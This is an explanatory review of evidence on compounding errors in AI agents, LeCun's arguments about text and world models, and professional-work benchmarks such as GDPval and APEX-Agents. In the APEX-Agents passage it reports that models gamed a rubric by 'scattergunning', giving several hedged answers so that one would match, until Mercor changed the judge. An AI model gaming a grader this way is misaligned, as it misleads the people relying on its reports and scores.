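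*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) tested the constant-error idea on data from METR, an organisation that measures what AI agents can do. On 170 tasks, mostly in software and research engineering, a constant rate of failure per minute of human working time fitted the results about as well as METR's own curve. Each agent would then have a half-life, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. An agent with a one-hour half-life would have a 25% chance on a two-hour task. It would reach 80% reliability only on tasks about a third as long as its half-life, and 99% only on tasks about a seventieth as long. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the data, METR had estimated 59 minutes at 50% reliability and 15 minutes at 80%, a ratio of about a quarter, which is fairly close to the predicted third. Ord took the fit as a sign that agents were bad at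 recovering from earlier mistakes. People's success rates fell more slowly with task length. They succeeded about half the time at an hour and a half and still more than 20% of the time at twelve hours, where a constant rate would predict about 6%.

In February 2026, Ord withdrew the hypothesis in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. The Weibull, a more flexible curve, has an extra parameter for whether the rate of failure rises or falls during a task. A value of 1 means a constant rate, and lower values mean a falling one. In the METR data, the value was below 1 for every model, near 0.6 for most of them, and about 0.37 for people. Newer models had a lower rate of failure throughout, but the shape of their curves had barely changed. A falling rate would make LeCun's formula too pessimistic about very long tasks and too optimistic about short ones.

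But a falling curve may not show what happens within a task. Imagine that an agent fails half the tasks in a collection at a steady 50% per hour and the other half at a steady 10% per hour. Its average success is 70% on one-hour tasks, 53% on two-hour tasks and 36% on four-hour tasks. A single constant rate would predict 49% and 24% for the longer ones. The agent beats those predictions because the easy tasks make up a growing share of its successes, not because it gets more reliable as it works. Ord had raised this possibility in a footnote, and Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proved that a constant, a falling and even a rising rate of failure within tasks can produce the same curve of this type.

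Repeated runs of the same task show how much of the variation comes from differences between tasks. When Zhao used them to reanalyse METR's data, the evidence for a falling rate disappeared, and the results for several of the strongest models suggested a rising one. That interpretation depends on the first hour of a ten-hour task being as hard as a one-hour task, so Zhao tested a similar assumption on chains of arithmetic in which each result feeds into the next. Some chains had 24 steps, and others had the same 24 followed by 24 more. In the first experiment, Qwen3-8B, a small reasoning model, got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the chain ended there, but in only 573 of 800 when it continued. With gpt-oss-20b, another open model, doubling the chain from 48 to 96 steps lowered accuracy on the first 48 by 31.5 percentage points.

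The same steps were therefore harder when they were part of a longer job. The longer lists of numbers in the prompt accounted for most of the effect in the first model and about half in the second, although for Qwen3-8B they added only 144 tokens. A similar effect may explain why, in Khanal and colleagues' data, GLM-4.5 Air stopped before finishing the first subtask in 1% of episodes on the shortest tasks but 25% on the longest. They attributed this to compounding errors, but a model that stops this early has had little time to accumulate errors, so the longer tasks were probably harder from the start.

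Both of Zhao's models also failed disproportionately often in the second half of a long chain. This is the opposite of what Ord's revised view would suggest, at least for small models on this one kind of task. But when Zhao gave Qwen3-8B the correct result of step 24 and asked for the rest as a new task, its error rate fell back to about that of a short chain. Cutting a job into short pieces therefore works, as long as someone or something ensures that each piece starts from a correct result.

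### A million steps without an error

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) applied this approach to the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. In earlier experiments, reasoning models usually solved the puzzle with five or six disks but failed almost completely as more were added.

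The researchers split the puzzle into single moves and used gpt-4.1-mini, a small model without trained reasoning. For each move, they gave a fresh copy of the model the current position, the previous move and a strategy that solves the puzzle. The system sampled several answers, threw away any badly formatted or unusually long ones, and accepted a move once it was three votes ahead of every alternative. It made all 1,048,575 moves correctly.

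Voting works so well because it makes an error on any one move far less likely. If a single answer is wrong once in a thousand times, the chance of a million correct moves in a row is practically zero. If a wrong move has to get three votes ahead of the right one, it wins only about once in a billion times, and the whole run succeeds about 99.9% of the time. The number of votes needed per move grows only with the logarithm of the number of moves, so a much longer job needs only slightly more votes per move.

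However, each vote has to cover only a small step. When it covers a long stretch of work, two samples seldom agree in every detail, and Meyerson and colleagues calculated that the cost rises exponentially with the length of the stretch. This probably explains why Sinha and colleagues gained little from majority voting over the answers to whole turns. Voting also fails if the model is more likely to make one particular mistake than to get the step right. One move in the Hanoi run took 18 rounds to settle. Meyerson and colleagues also supplied the strategy and the division into steps, and working those out is most of the job in much professional work.

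The Hanoi system had no outside check on what was right. With one, such as a proof checker, an output can be far longer. On 20 November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers, which he had found with Anthropic's model Claude. The proof was roughly 17 million lines of code. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reported that the Lean Focused Research Organization and the Mathlib Initiative endorsed it the next day. Maier's *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) pointed out that Alpöge released it only as Lean source code, not as a conventional paper.

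If Claude had written those lines in one pass with nothing to check them, it would have needed an error rate of about 4 in 100 million lines to have an even chance of producing a correct proof. Claude did not need to be that accurate, because Lean rejects faulty steps and Claude can replace them. Wrong attempts take time but do no lasting damage. The proof is a clear counterexample to (1 − e)ⁿ as a description of a model working with a checker. It is weaker evidence about what a model can do alone, since Alpöge also guided the search, and few professions have anything like Lean.

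### Why rising scores do not test the formula

It is tempting to treat higher scores on long tasks as a refutation of LeCun. But his formula allows them. Setting P(correct) to one half and solving for n gives the length at which a model has even odds:

n = ln(0.5)/ln(1 − e) ≈ 0.69/e

Sinha and colleagues derived a general relation between error rate and task length from assumptions like LeCun's. Cutting the per-step error rate, e, tenfold makes feasible tasks ten times longer. On a benchmark whose tasks all take 500 steps and allow no mistakes, a model with an e of 1% would score 0.7%, one with an e of 0.1% would score 61%, and one with an e of 0.01% would score 95%. The score would rise this much even though the formula held exactly for every model.

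Razied had used the same relationship to complain that halving the error rate would be an outstanding feat but would only double the length of a coherent text. Whether the relationship limits progress depends on how hard it is to halve e. If each halving took twice as much computing power as the last, progress would eventually be limited by the computing power available, but the exponential would be no obstacle in practice if better training kept halving e with little extra computing power. The formula would produce a plateau only if e stopped falling at some level above zero, and LeCun doesn't say in his argument what that level is or why there should be one.

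A test of the formula has to hold the model fixed and vary the length of the task. If the chance of an error at each step is constant and errors can't be repaired, the logarithm of the success rate falls in a straight line as steps are added. If the model repairs its mistakes, the line flattens. Based on Zhao's results, the longer tasks also have to contain the shorter ones, and someone has to record at fixed points whether the work is still correct. A single score for each model, averaged over tasks of different lengths, can't be used to determine whether a model makes fewer mistakes or has become better at fixing them.

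## Arguments from training data, the training objective and the physical world

A model that corrected every mistake it made could still fail at a job because it had never learned what the job required. LeCun thinks text contains too little information about the world, and that models trained to predict tokens cannot learn how the physical world behaves. Other researchers have found that next-token training itself is flawed, because a model can learn to continue a plan without learning to make one.

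### The four-year-old's data

LeCun often compares the amount of data used to train a language model with the amount a small child takes in through sight. The latest version of this comparison appears in IT之家's *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练AI永远无法达到人类水平智能* (2026), a Chinese news report whose title means that AI trained only on text can never reach human-level intelligence. A large model trains on 20 to 30 trillion tokens, nearly all the text publicly available on the internet. At three bytes per token, that is 60 to 90 terabytes, which LeCun rounds to 100. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and at 2 megabytes per second the optic nerve has carried about 115 terabytes in that time. LeCun concludes from these similar totals that training on text alone will never be enough.

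That conclusion is odd because the two numbers are roughly equal. In 2024, LeCun used different figures, with a far wider gap between them, in Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*.

| | 2024 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens of text | 10 trillion | 20–30 trillion |
| Bytes per token | 2 | 3 |
| Total text | 20 TB | 60–90 TB |
| Rate of the optic nerve | 20 MB per second | 2 MB per second |
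| Child's visual data by age four | about 1,150 TB | about 115 TB |
| Child's data divided by the model's | about 58 | about 1.3 to 1.9 |

Most of the change comes from the figure for the optic nerve. *Highlights from Lex Fridman's interview of Yann LeCun*, a post that checked his 2024 figures, found an estimate of 8.75 megabits a second for each eye, or about 2 megabytes a second for both. It added that the real information content was probably orders of magnitude lower. LeCun could argue from the old figures that there was too little text, but under the new ones the model has had about as much data as the child, so any shortage has to be in what the data contain.

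Bytes are a poor measure of how much a learner can learn from data. By LeCun's count, a child who stares at a blank wall for an hour takes in 7.2 gigabytes, as much as the text of some 20,000 books. His research assumes that most visual detail is useless to a learner. In the 2024 interview he said that no system could predict the texture of a carpet it had not yet seen, so the models he favours predict an abstract summary of a scene that leaves out such detail. Children born blind reach human-level intelligence without the optic nerve's 115 terabytes, though LeCun noted that touch has a similar bandwidth.

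The argument is stronger as a claim about what text covers. Fridman suggested that text is highly compressed and that a model could infer physics from it. In his example, people joke about someone knocking over a cup, and from enough jokes a model could work out that cups fall and break. LeCun replied that people don't need to tell each other what everybody knows, so most of what babies learn by watching never gets written down. Both are probably right about some knowledge, and counting bytes can't determine how much.

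It is also unclear how far an argument about text applies to current models, which train on images and video too. In 2024 LeCun dismissed the image-reading models of the time as "hacks" that had not learned from video. By October 2026, as Jo reported, he accepted that language models capture the knowledge in text, images and video, but objected that they still lacked a reliable grasp of physical cause and effect. More data of the same kinds would not answer that objection, because it is about how the models learn.

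Models also learn from their own attempts at tasks. In an earlier interview with Fridman, *Yann LeCun: Dark Matter of Intelligence and Self-Supervised Learning* (2022), LeCun pointed out that reinforcement learning gives a machine a single number per attempt, so it needs an enormous number of attempts to learn anything complicated. A pass-or-fail score carries at most one bit, so a million of them carry at most 125 kilobytes. But the number of bytes is a poor guide to how much this training changes a model. The models that Sinha and colleagues found to be undisturbed by their own earlier mistakes had all been trained this way. Pretraining had presumably supplied most of what those models knew, and a small amount of feedback was enough to change how they used it.

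If the data argument is right, models should have trouble with professional desk work when the documents describe physical things. A model that has read every engineering manual might still approve a drawing that leaves no room for a spanner to reach a bolt. The argument gives little reason to expect trouble with contracts or accounts, which are already about words and numbers. It also suggests that gains from adding public text will run out, because there is little left to add. But agents can produce more training data by attempting tasks, and computing power and the supply of good tasks limit how much they can produce.

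### A planning task that next-token training gets wrong

*The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, by Gregor Bachmann and Vaishnavh Nagarajan, argues that training can fail to produce an accurate next-token predictor even when the data contains everything a model needs. Software that checks the steps and backtracks can correct mistakes a model makes while writing out a good plan, but only if the model learned the plan in training.

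Their demonstration uses a star-shaped network, with several arms leading out from a centre. Every point has a number. Suppose the centre is 7 and the arms are 7→3→12→5 and 7→9→4→8. The model gets the six links in shuffled order and has to write the route from 7 to 8, which is 7, 9, 4, 8.

The puzzle is easy to solve backwards. Only one link ends at 8, and it starts at 4. Only one link ends at 4, and it starts at 9, which connects to the centre. A model that writes the route forwards has to do these lookups internally before it writes 9, because both arms look equally good from the centre.

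Ordinary training lets the model avoid learning to do this. When it is learning to predict the 4, its input already includes the correct 9, so it only has to find the link that starts at 9. It can then find the 8 in the same way. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's involuntary cues. Once the model has learned the cheat, only the 9 can still teach it to plan. Getting the 9 right takes a chain of correct lookups, and training gives no credit for a partly correct chain. If each of five steps had ten candidate operations, there would be 100,000 combinations to search. More examples would not help, because the cheat works on all of them.

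Bachmann and Nagarajan trained a small transformer, the pretrained GPT-2 Large and Mamba on 200,000 such puzzles, until the models fitted the training examples perfectly. On new puzzles of the same shape, the models did about as well as if they had picked an arm at random, which would give 20% with five arms. When the researchers supplied a randomly chosen first step, the models almost always followed that arm to its end. Yet even models trained from scratch could learn to write the route backwards, so the networks could represent a solution, but training them to write it forwards had failed to teach it. In another experiment, the researchers replaced the earlier part of the answer with dummy tokens during training so that the trick could not work. Most models then failed to learn the task at all, but some solved the easier puzzles.

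Later researchers used the star puzzle to test new training methods. *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models* (2024) noted that the dummy-token method was inconsistent, but took its successes as further evidence against next-token training. *Predicting the Order of Upcoming Tokens Improves Language Modeling* (2025) compared several objectives on small transformers. On puzzles with five arms and a path length of five, only the model that also learned to predict the order of upcoming tokens got a perfect score. In *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025), the network also learned to predict its own next internal state. It solved close to 100% of the puzzles in every shape tested, and predicted the next token of ordinary text as well as a standard model.

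Training a model to predict several tokens ahead has had mixed results. It failed on the five-arm puzzles in the 2025 comparison. But *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction* (2026) found that a two-layer transformer trained to look two tokens ahead learned to reason backwards from the goal, and that a larger one showed the same pattern on five-arm puzzles. Noci, Bachmann and colleagues (2026) tried another remedy in *Thinking into the Future*. Their model ran several steps ahead internally at selected points before choosing a token, and it clearly beat ordinary autoregressive models at mazes and Sudoku.

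The models in these studies still write one token at a time, so the flaw the studies correct is in the training. The experiments used small networks and puzzles, and do not show how much planning ability a large model loses by training on next tokens alone. A large model may keep some of that ability. *Alternatives To Next Token Prediction In Text Generation* (2025), a survey, describes experiments in which researchers could read the next two or three tokens from the middle layers of GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. The survey calls this planning, which is generous, because the information that determines one word often determines the next few.

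Written reasoning is a simpler solution, because a model that writes the route backwards before answering turns the hard version of the puzzle into the easy one. Bachmann and Nagarajan say their result is consistent with Malach's proof because their training data left out the intermediate steps that the proof requires. A checker would also help, since a model that picks one of five arms at random needs five attempts on average. But a job with ten such choices and a check only at the end would take nearly ten million attempts, so at some point the model has to learn to plan.

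Many professional documents have the same structure as the puzzle. The definitions at the front of a contract depend on the clauses that follow, and an executive summary depends on the analysis after it. A model trained only to continue finished documents might learn to write clauses that fit the definitions without learning how to choose the definitions. Writing in one pass, it would then produce an arbitrary opening and make the rest fit it. Bachmann and Nagarajan conjectured that a model writing fiction would similarly invent an arbitrary conflict and later force a contrived resolution. The argument therefore predicts weak first drafts from models that cannot plan or revise, but it has much less bearing on an agent that does the analysis first and writes the summary last.

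### LeCun's position on the physical world

Nam reported in October 2026 that LeCun thinks the models succeed in code and mathematics because these are predictable sequences, while most of the real world is not. LeCun gave the technical reason in the 2024 interview, saying that nobody knows how to assign useful probabilities to every possible next frame of a video, as a language model does for tokens. His group at Meta had spent about ten years trying to learn good representations of the world from systems that predicted pixels, and he called the result "a complete failure".

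The best reply is that an agent, like a driver, can act sensibly without predicting every pixel. LeCun agrees, which is why his world models predict summaries instead of pixels. The dispute is over whether a model that writes tokens can learn good enough summaries for itself, and ten years of failure with other methods is only indirect evidence on that question. Robots' limited abilities are also hard to interpret, because they could result from a shortage of recorded movements or poor hardware as well as from the method of prediction.

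In Seoul, LeCun said that any system acting "in the real world or the digital world" must be able to predict the consequences of its own actions. His argument would therefore cover much desk work as well as robotics, since an agent that edits a company's accounts is acting in a digital world. But an agent working in software can often test an action instead of predicting its result, for example by running a program on a copy of the data. The argument is stronger for actions that can't be tested first, such as sending an offer to a client.

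He attributes models' success in mathematics and code to the predictability of formal languages, but another possible explanation is that a machine can check the work in those fields. The two explanations lead to different predictions about desk work. The prose of a legal memo is fairly predictable, but no program can check whether its advice is sound. Models should therefore write memos about as well as they write code if predictability is what matters, but less well if checking is.

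Predictability doesn't easily explain new mathematics. According to 박 (2026), in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*, LeCun said at the same event that current AI only replays accumulated human knowledge, except in mathematics and software development. If a model can go beyond what people already know in mathematics, it is producing proofs nobody has written before, and it isn't clear in what sense those are predictable sequences.

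### Refinement or retreat

LeCun's argument about the physical world has hardly changed. In 2022 he contrasted self-driving cars with teenagers, who learn to drive in about 20 hours, and said that machines had not matched the common sense of a house cat. In 2024 he cited Moravec's paradox, the roboticist Hans Moravec's observation that chess and calculus are easy for computers but things any person does without thinking are hard. LeCun added that language models could pass the bar exam but could not clear a dinner table. His distinction between exam performance and physical skill therefore predates 2026, and he had allowed for high scores on professional exams before most of the gains in question.

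He has retreated on reasoning. In 2022 he called the ability to learn world models the key to machines that can reason. In the 2024 interview he said that language models "can't really reason", and PYMNTS's *Meta AI Head* quotes him telling the Financial Times that May that they could not do so "in any reasonable definition of the term". By July 2026, when he spoke in Paris, his complaint had changed. According to *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026), it was now that the models handle sequences of symbols well and pass exams but will not lead to real intelligence. In October he granted that AI could prove theorems, and a reasonable definition of reasoning would include proving new ones.

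LeCun could answer that the systems have changed, and to some extent they have. In 2024 he expected that systems that plan their answers would appear within a few years, but he said their blueprint would be "extremely different" from autoregressive language models. They would search for a good answer in an abstract space before putting it into words. The reasoning models that arrived that September still write out their reasoning token by token, and they apply more computation to a hard question by writing more. He was right that the models of early 2024 lacked something important, but he overestimated how different their successors would have to be.

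LeCun made his current claim about the physical world in advance, but he made his concession about reasoning after the results came in. His theory of predictable sequences connects the two, but it did not lead him to expect success in mathematics in 2024.

### The object on the pushed table

One of LeCun's claims about physical common sense was specific enough to check. In the 2022 interview, he said everyone knows that if you put an object on a table and push the table, the object will move too. He believed that no text in the world explained this, so a machine trained on text would never learn it, however powerful it was: "your GPT 5000 or whatever it is, it's never gonna learn about this".

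He was wrong about the text. Introductory physics courses commonly ask students when a crate on the bed of an accelerating truck will begin to slip, which is the same problem with a truck in place of the table. A book that explains when the crate slips also explains why it otherwise moves with the truck.

There seems to be no systematic published test of LeCun's question on later models, so it is harder to say exactly how they did. The nearest evidence comes from some easy problems that OpenAI's GPT-2 had failed, which Marcus published in January 2020. *GPT-4 solves Gary Marcus-induced flubs*, a forum post, reports that GPT-4 was given a selection of them with a short instruction and answered all of them correctly. The selection did not include LeCun's question, but the result shows how quickly a list of simple failures can go out of date.

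A correct answer from a current model would be weak evidence about what a model can learn from text alone, because transcripts of the interview contain both the question and the answer, and current models also learn from images and video. A fair test would use a model trained only on text from before the interview and would change the details, such as by putting a marble on the table or jerking the table away instead of pushing it. A model that had only memorised "the object moves with the table" would get some of these variations wrong.

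By 2024 LeCun's claim was much weaker. He told Fridman that a model could probably learn from text that nobody gets from New York to Paris by snapping their fingers, but that it probably couldn't judge some more complex situations. He also said that most of what people learn as babies is absent from text, whereas in 2022 he had said that the information about the table was "not present in any text".

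The weaker claim is more plausible, and it matters for desk work. An insurance assessor deciding whether an accident could have happened as the driver described it faces a version of the table question, usually one that no textbook covers. If LeCun is right, models will do worse on such cases than on equally difficult questions about the wording of the policy.

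## What professional-work benchmarks measure and how scores have risen

Most of the evidence on how well models do desk work comes from professional-work benchmarks. The five most relevant here are GDPval, APEX-Agents, the Remote Labor Index, Agents' Last Exam and GDPx. Scores on all five have risen, but a score of 50% means something different on each, and the makers of two of them changed the set of tasks while scores were rising.

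### Where the tasks come from

OpenAI published the GDPval benchmark in September 2025. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2026) covers 44 occupations in which at least 60% of the work is digital, drawn from the nine sectors that contribute most to US GDP. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks modelled on work they had done, and OpenAI made 220 of them public. A task takes an expert about seven hours on average. The benchmark leaves out physical work, proprietary software, communication between people, and anything that needs a lot of tacit knowledge, the know-how that people pick up on the job and rarely write down.

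APEX-Agents comes from Mercor, a company that hires experts to produce tests and training data for AI developers. To build the benchmark, Vidgen, Mann and colleagues (2026, *APEX-Agents*) put investment bankers, management consultants and corporate lawyers into teams that worked on invented projects for five to ten days. Each project produced a "world" of about 166 files, including emails, spreadsheets and drafts. Experts then wrote 480 tasks that an agent can complete only by finding the right files. They estimated that a task takes 1.8 hours on average, which was probably too high, because other experts who did 96 of the tasks from scratch averaged 1.37 hours per task, against an estimate of 1.70 for the same tasks. In 422 of the 480 tasks, the agent only has to send a message, for example one giving the ratio of a company's share price to its earnings.

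*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark of 240 completed commissions, most of them from freelancers on the platform Upwork. Each includes the brief, the input files and the work the freelancer delivered. Many are visual, such as product animations, architectural renderings and 3D models. The freelancers reported a median of 11.5 hours per project, and a minority of very long projects raised the mean to 28.9. The researchers left out work that requires contact with other people, work whose results take time to appear (such as improving a site's search ranking), and work that graders could not easily inspect in a web viewer (such as back-end programming).

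To build *Agents' Last Exam*, Sun, Han and colleagues (2026) asked more than 250 experts for past projects that had taken them days or weeks. The benchmark has 1,490 tasks in 55 fields, including circuit-board layout, brain imaging and option pricing. Scripts do most of the grading by comparing an agent's files with a hidden reference, so a task qualifies only if there is something definite to check. The researchers give "Design an RPG game with monsters" as an example of an unsuitable task. Rebuilding a particular existing game is suitable, because a program can compare the copy with the original. The benchmark therefore contains little work that is fairly predictable as text but that no program can check, which is the kind of work on which LeCun's explanation of the models' success and its rival disagree.

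SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and AI, released the newest benchmark, GDPx, on 1 November 2026. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) describes 206 tasks from 14 specialist suppliers in 11 fields, including chip design, quantitative trading, law and AI research. Kan and colleagues deliberately left out government and real estate. They argue that the best models already aren't worth their price for much ordinary work, so a test of those models should concentrate on the fields where they will matter most.

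| Benchmark | Source of tasks | Human time per task | Grading | Left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | Experts, from their past work | 7 hours on average | Experts compare unlabelled work by a model and a professional | Physical work, communication with people, proprietary software |
| APEX-Agents | Experts, inside invented projects | 1 to 2 hours | A model checks about four criteria per task, and one miss fails the task | Web research and all fields except banking, consulting and law |
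| Remote Labor Index | Real freelance projects | 29 hours on average, median 11.5 | People decide whether a reasonable client would accept the work | Contact with people, slow results, back-end programming |
| Agents' Last Exam | Experts' finished projects | Hours to weeks | Mostly scripts, against a hidden reference | Physical sectors and work with nothing definite to check |
| GDPx | Specialist suppliers | – | All-or-nothing by default in law and finance | Fields where the best models matter less, such as real estate |

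### One GDPval task from prompt to grade

Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, prints one GDPval task in full in its *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark*. The model takes the role of a touring band's sound technician and has to produce a stage plot, a one-page diagram showing each venue who stands where and what equipment they need.

The prompt describes five musicians. The two lead singers use earpieces, so the signal from each of their microphones has to be split, with one copy going to the earpiece and the other to the venue's sound desk. The drummer also sings but has no earpiece, and wants a floor speaker at about the ten o'clock position. The bass player wants a microphone for talking to the crowd, and brings an accordion and an acoustic guitar that each need a connection box. The model has to draw this with icons on a landscape page, with the front of the stage at the bottom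 and numbered lists of inputs and outputs at the top.

It also has to number the floor speakers anticlockwise from stage right, which is easy to get wrong. Stage right is the performers' right as they face the audience, so it is on the left of this page. From there, the numbering runs along the front of the stage through the bass player, the two singers and the guitarist, and ends with the drummer, who normally sits at the back. A model that put stage right on the right-hand side would produce a neat diagram with the layout reversed.

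The model works alone and produces a PDF. An expert in the occupation then receives the prompt and two unlabelled PDFs, one from the model and one from a professional, and decides which is better or calls a tie. In the original study, each model attempted every public task three times and three experts graded each attempt, giving nine verdicts per task and 1,980 per model. The headline score is the share of verdicts in which the model wins or ties. Each comparison took more than an hour on average.

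The grading was not perfectly blind, because Claude tended to write in the first person and xAI's Grok occasionally referred to itself by name. Experts agreed with one another only 71% of the time, so even excellent work will lose some comparisons because of a grader's taste. The highest achievable score is therefore probably well below 100%.

### How far scores have risen

The best model in the original GDPval study, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6% of comparisons. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, a review by Brand and Burnham (2026) for the research group Epoch AI, reports that the top score had reached 74% by February 2026, from GPT-5.2 Pro (60% wins and 14% ties). Both scores include ties as well as wins, so two equally good professionals who tied 14% of the time would each score 57%. GPT-5.2 Pro scored well above that, which means that experts preferred its work on these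 tasks to a professional's more often than not.

There is no later score on quite the same basis. OpenAI left GDPval out of the results it published with GPT-6 Astra. In November 2026, Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* reported 88.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 on GDPval's public tasks but did not state what the percentage counts, so that score can't be added to the series that runs from 47.6% to 74%.

Mercor's figures are more useful for checking whether memorised answers explain the scores, because the company also wrote 132 new tasks of the same kind. Opus 5.5 scored 75.8% on those, 12.5 points lower than on the public ones. Either the public tasks were in the training data or the new ones are harder. In an earlier list from Mercor, the previous model, Opus 5, scored 85.6% on the public tasks and 62.9% on the new ones. From Opus 5 to Opus 5.5, the score rose by less than three points on the public tasks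 and by almost 13 on the new ones. If Mercor kept the new tasks private and unchanged, memorised answers can't explain the gain on them.

APEX-Agents measures Pass@1, the share of tasks on which a single attempt meets every criterion. The top score was 24.0% at launch in January 2026 (Gemini 3 Flash) and 30% in February (Claude Opus 4.6), and Mercor later reported 49.6% for Gemini 3.5 Flash. Then, in early July, Mercor noticed that hedging was raising models' scores. The rubric checked only whether the right answer was present, so an agent that gave two valuations of a company passed if either was correct. Mercor called this "scattergunning" and removed or withheld the scores of models that did it.

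In *Introducing APEX-Agents 1.1*, Bennett, Vidgen and colleagues (2026) cut the test to 240 tasks, added missing information to the files, and brought in a new judge that gives no credit for hedged answers. They reported that the clearer tasks had raised scores overall. Claude Fable 5.1 led the new version with 68.6% on 8 September, and by 22 November Gemini 4 Carbon had reached 84.2%. Mercor's *APEX newsletter* labels these scores Pass@1, the same metric used in January, but the tasks and judge have changed. The rise from 30% to 84.2% therefore combines improvement in the models with changes to the test. The rise of 15.6 points in eleven weeks on version 1.1 avoids this problem.

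Scores on the Remote Labor Index started much lower. In October 2025, the best agent completed 2.5% of projects to a standard a client would accept, and by February 2026 the top score was 4%. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports 15.8% for Claude Fable 5. The newsletter Import AI (2026) dated the update to July and gave the figure as 16.1%. This result predates GPT-6 Astra and the Gemini 4 models, so it is older than the others.

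Human evaluators applied the same standard throughout, but the agents had a better scaffold by July. Each had up to 24 hours per project, more than 30 professional applications, and a second agent that inspected the work as a demanding client would and sent it back for revision. Some of the rise from 4% therefore came from the scaffold. With the same scaffold, GPT-5.5 scored 6.3% and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 8.3%. The gap between Opus 4.8's 8.3% and Fable 5's 15.8% is therefore better evidence of a difference between models than the rise from 4%. However, Fable 5 had a budget of $150 per project and the other two had $50, because Fable 5 costs more per token.

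Agents' Last Exam has two measures that are easy to confuse. The pass rate counts only tasks that an agent completes fully, while the mean score gives partial credit. At launch in June 2026, the best combination was GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's Codex scaffold, with a pass rate of 24.0%. It passed 38.1% of the easiest group of tasks and none of the hardest. Its mean scores on the three groups of tasks average roughly 42%. On 23 November, the leaderboard in Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1* had Gemini 4 Carbon in first place, with a pass rate of 45.9% and a mean score of 77.4%. The best pass rate had nearly doubled, but comparing the new mean score with the old pass rate would wrongly suggest that performance had tripled.

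OpenAI reported a score of 59.3% for GPT-6 Astra on this benchmark without naming the measure. The figure matches neither of Snorkel AI's results for Astra, a pass rate of 42.6% and a mean score of 73.1%. Pass rates are also not fully comparable between the two versions of the benchmark, because the public set shrank from 152 tasks to 122. No model appears on both leaderboards, so we can't tell from them whether the remaining tasks are easier. On the newer version, the pass rate rose from 30.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 42.6% for its successor, Astra.

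On GDPx, Claude Opus 5.5 had the top score at launch, 12%. By 26 November, GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 19.3%.

| Benchmark | Measure | Earlier top score | Latest top score | Are they comparable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | Wins or ties against a professional | 47.6% (Claude Opus 4.1, September 2025) | 74% (GPT-5.2 Pro, by February 2026) | Yes |
| APEX-Agents | Pass@1 | 30% (Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026) | 84.2% (Gemini 4 Carbon, November 2026) | No: new tasks and a new judge |
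| APEX-Agents 1.1 only | Pass@1 | 68.6% (Claude Fable 5.1, September 2026) | 84.2% (Gemini 4 Carbon, November 2026) | Yes |
| Remote Labor Index | Work a client would accept | 4% (Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026) | 15.8% (Claude Fable 5, July 2026) | Partly: a stronger scaffold |
| Agents' Last Exam | Tasks fully passed | 24.0% (GPT-5.5, June 2026) | 45.9% (Gemini 4 Carbon, November 2026) | Partly: fewer tasks |
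| GDPx | Overall score | 12% (Claude Opus 5.5, 1 November 2026) | 19.3% (GPT-6.2 Astra, 26 November 2026) | Yes |

GDPval and the Remote Labor Index give different results on whether longer jobs are harder for models. On GDPval, models did best on tasks of up to two hours, and their win rates fell steadily as tasks got longer. On the Remote Labor Index, the Center for AI Safety found that success rates stayed flat or rose slightly as projects took freelancers longer, so it declined to calculate time horizons of the kind METR publishes. Current models can finish some digital art in minutes that would take a person hours, but they can't reliably transcribe a piece of music, which is quick for a skilled musician. If errors accumulated with every hour of human work, success rates should have fallen. But in Khanal and colleagues' data, human hours poorly predicted the number of steps an agent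 took, so the lack of a decline is weak evidence against LeCun's formula.

### A rating with no human in it

GDPval-AA is Artificial Analysis's own version of GDPval, and people easily mistake its numbers for a continuation of OpenAI's. It uses GDPval's public tasks but compares models only with one another. The comparisons produce an Elo rating, a system that comes from chess. On the usual scale, the chance that A beats B depends on the difference between their ratings:

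P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

Artificial Analysis fixes the Elo rating of one model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, at 1600. The leader, Claude Opus 5.5, has 1866, which means that it should win about 82% of comparisons with the DeepSeek model. These predictions depend only on the differences between ratings, so adding 500 points to every rating would not change them. No professional's work is among the competitors, so the published ratings would be the same whether a typical professional belonged at 1500 or at 2500. The Remote Labor Index also uses Elo ratings, but Mazeika and colleagues included the freelancers' work and set its rating at 1000, so readers can see how far below the freelancers a model is.

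A further problem is that the judge is also a model, Gemini 3 Pro in the version that Brand and Burnham reviewed. The Center for AI Safety tested how well a model can do this job by building an automated judge for the Remote Labor Index and tuning it until it matched people's overall verdict on four earlier agents. The judge then passed far too many of the newer models' projects: 17.9% of GPT-5.5's, where people passed 6.25%, and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, where people passed 8.3%. It still put the models in nearly the right order.

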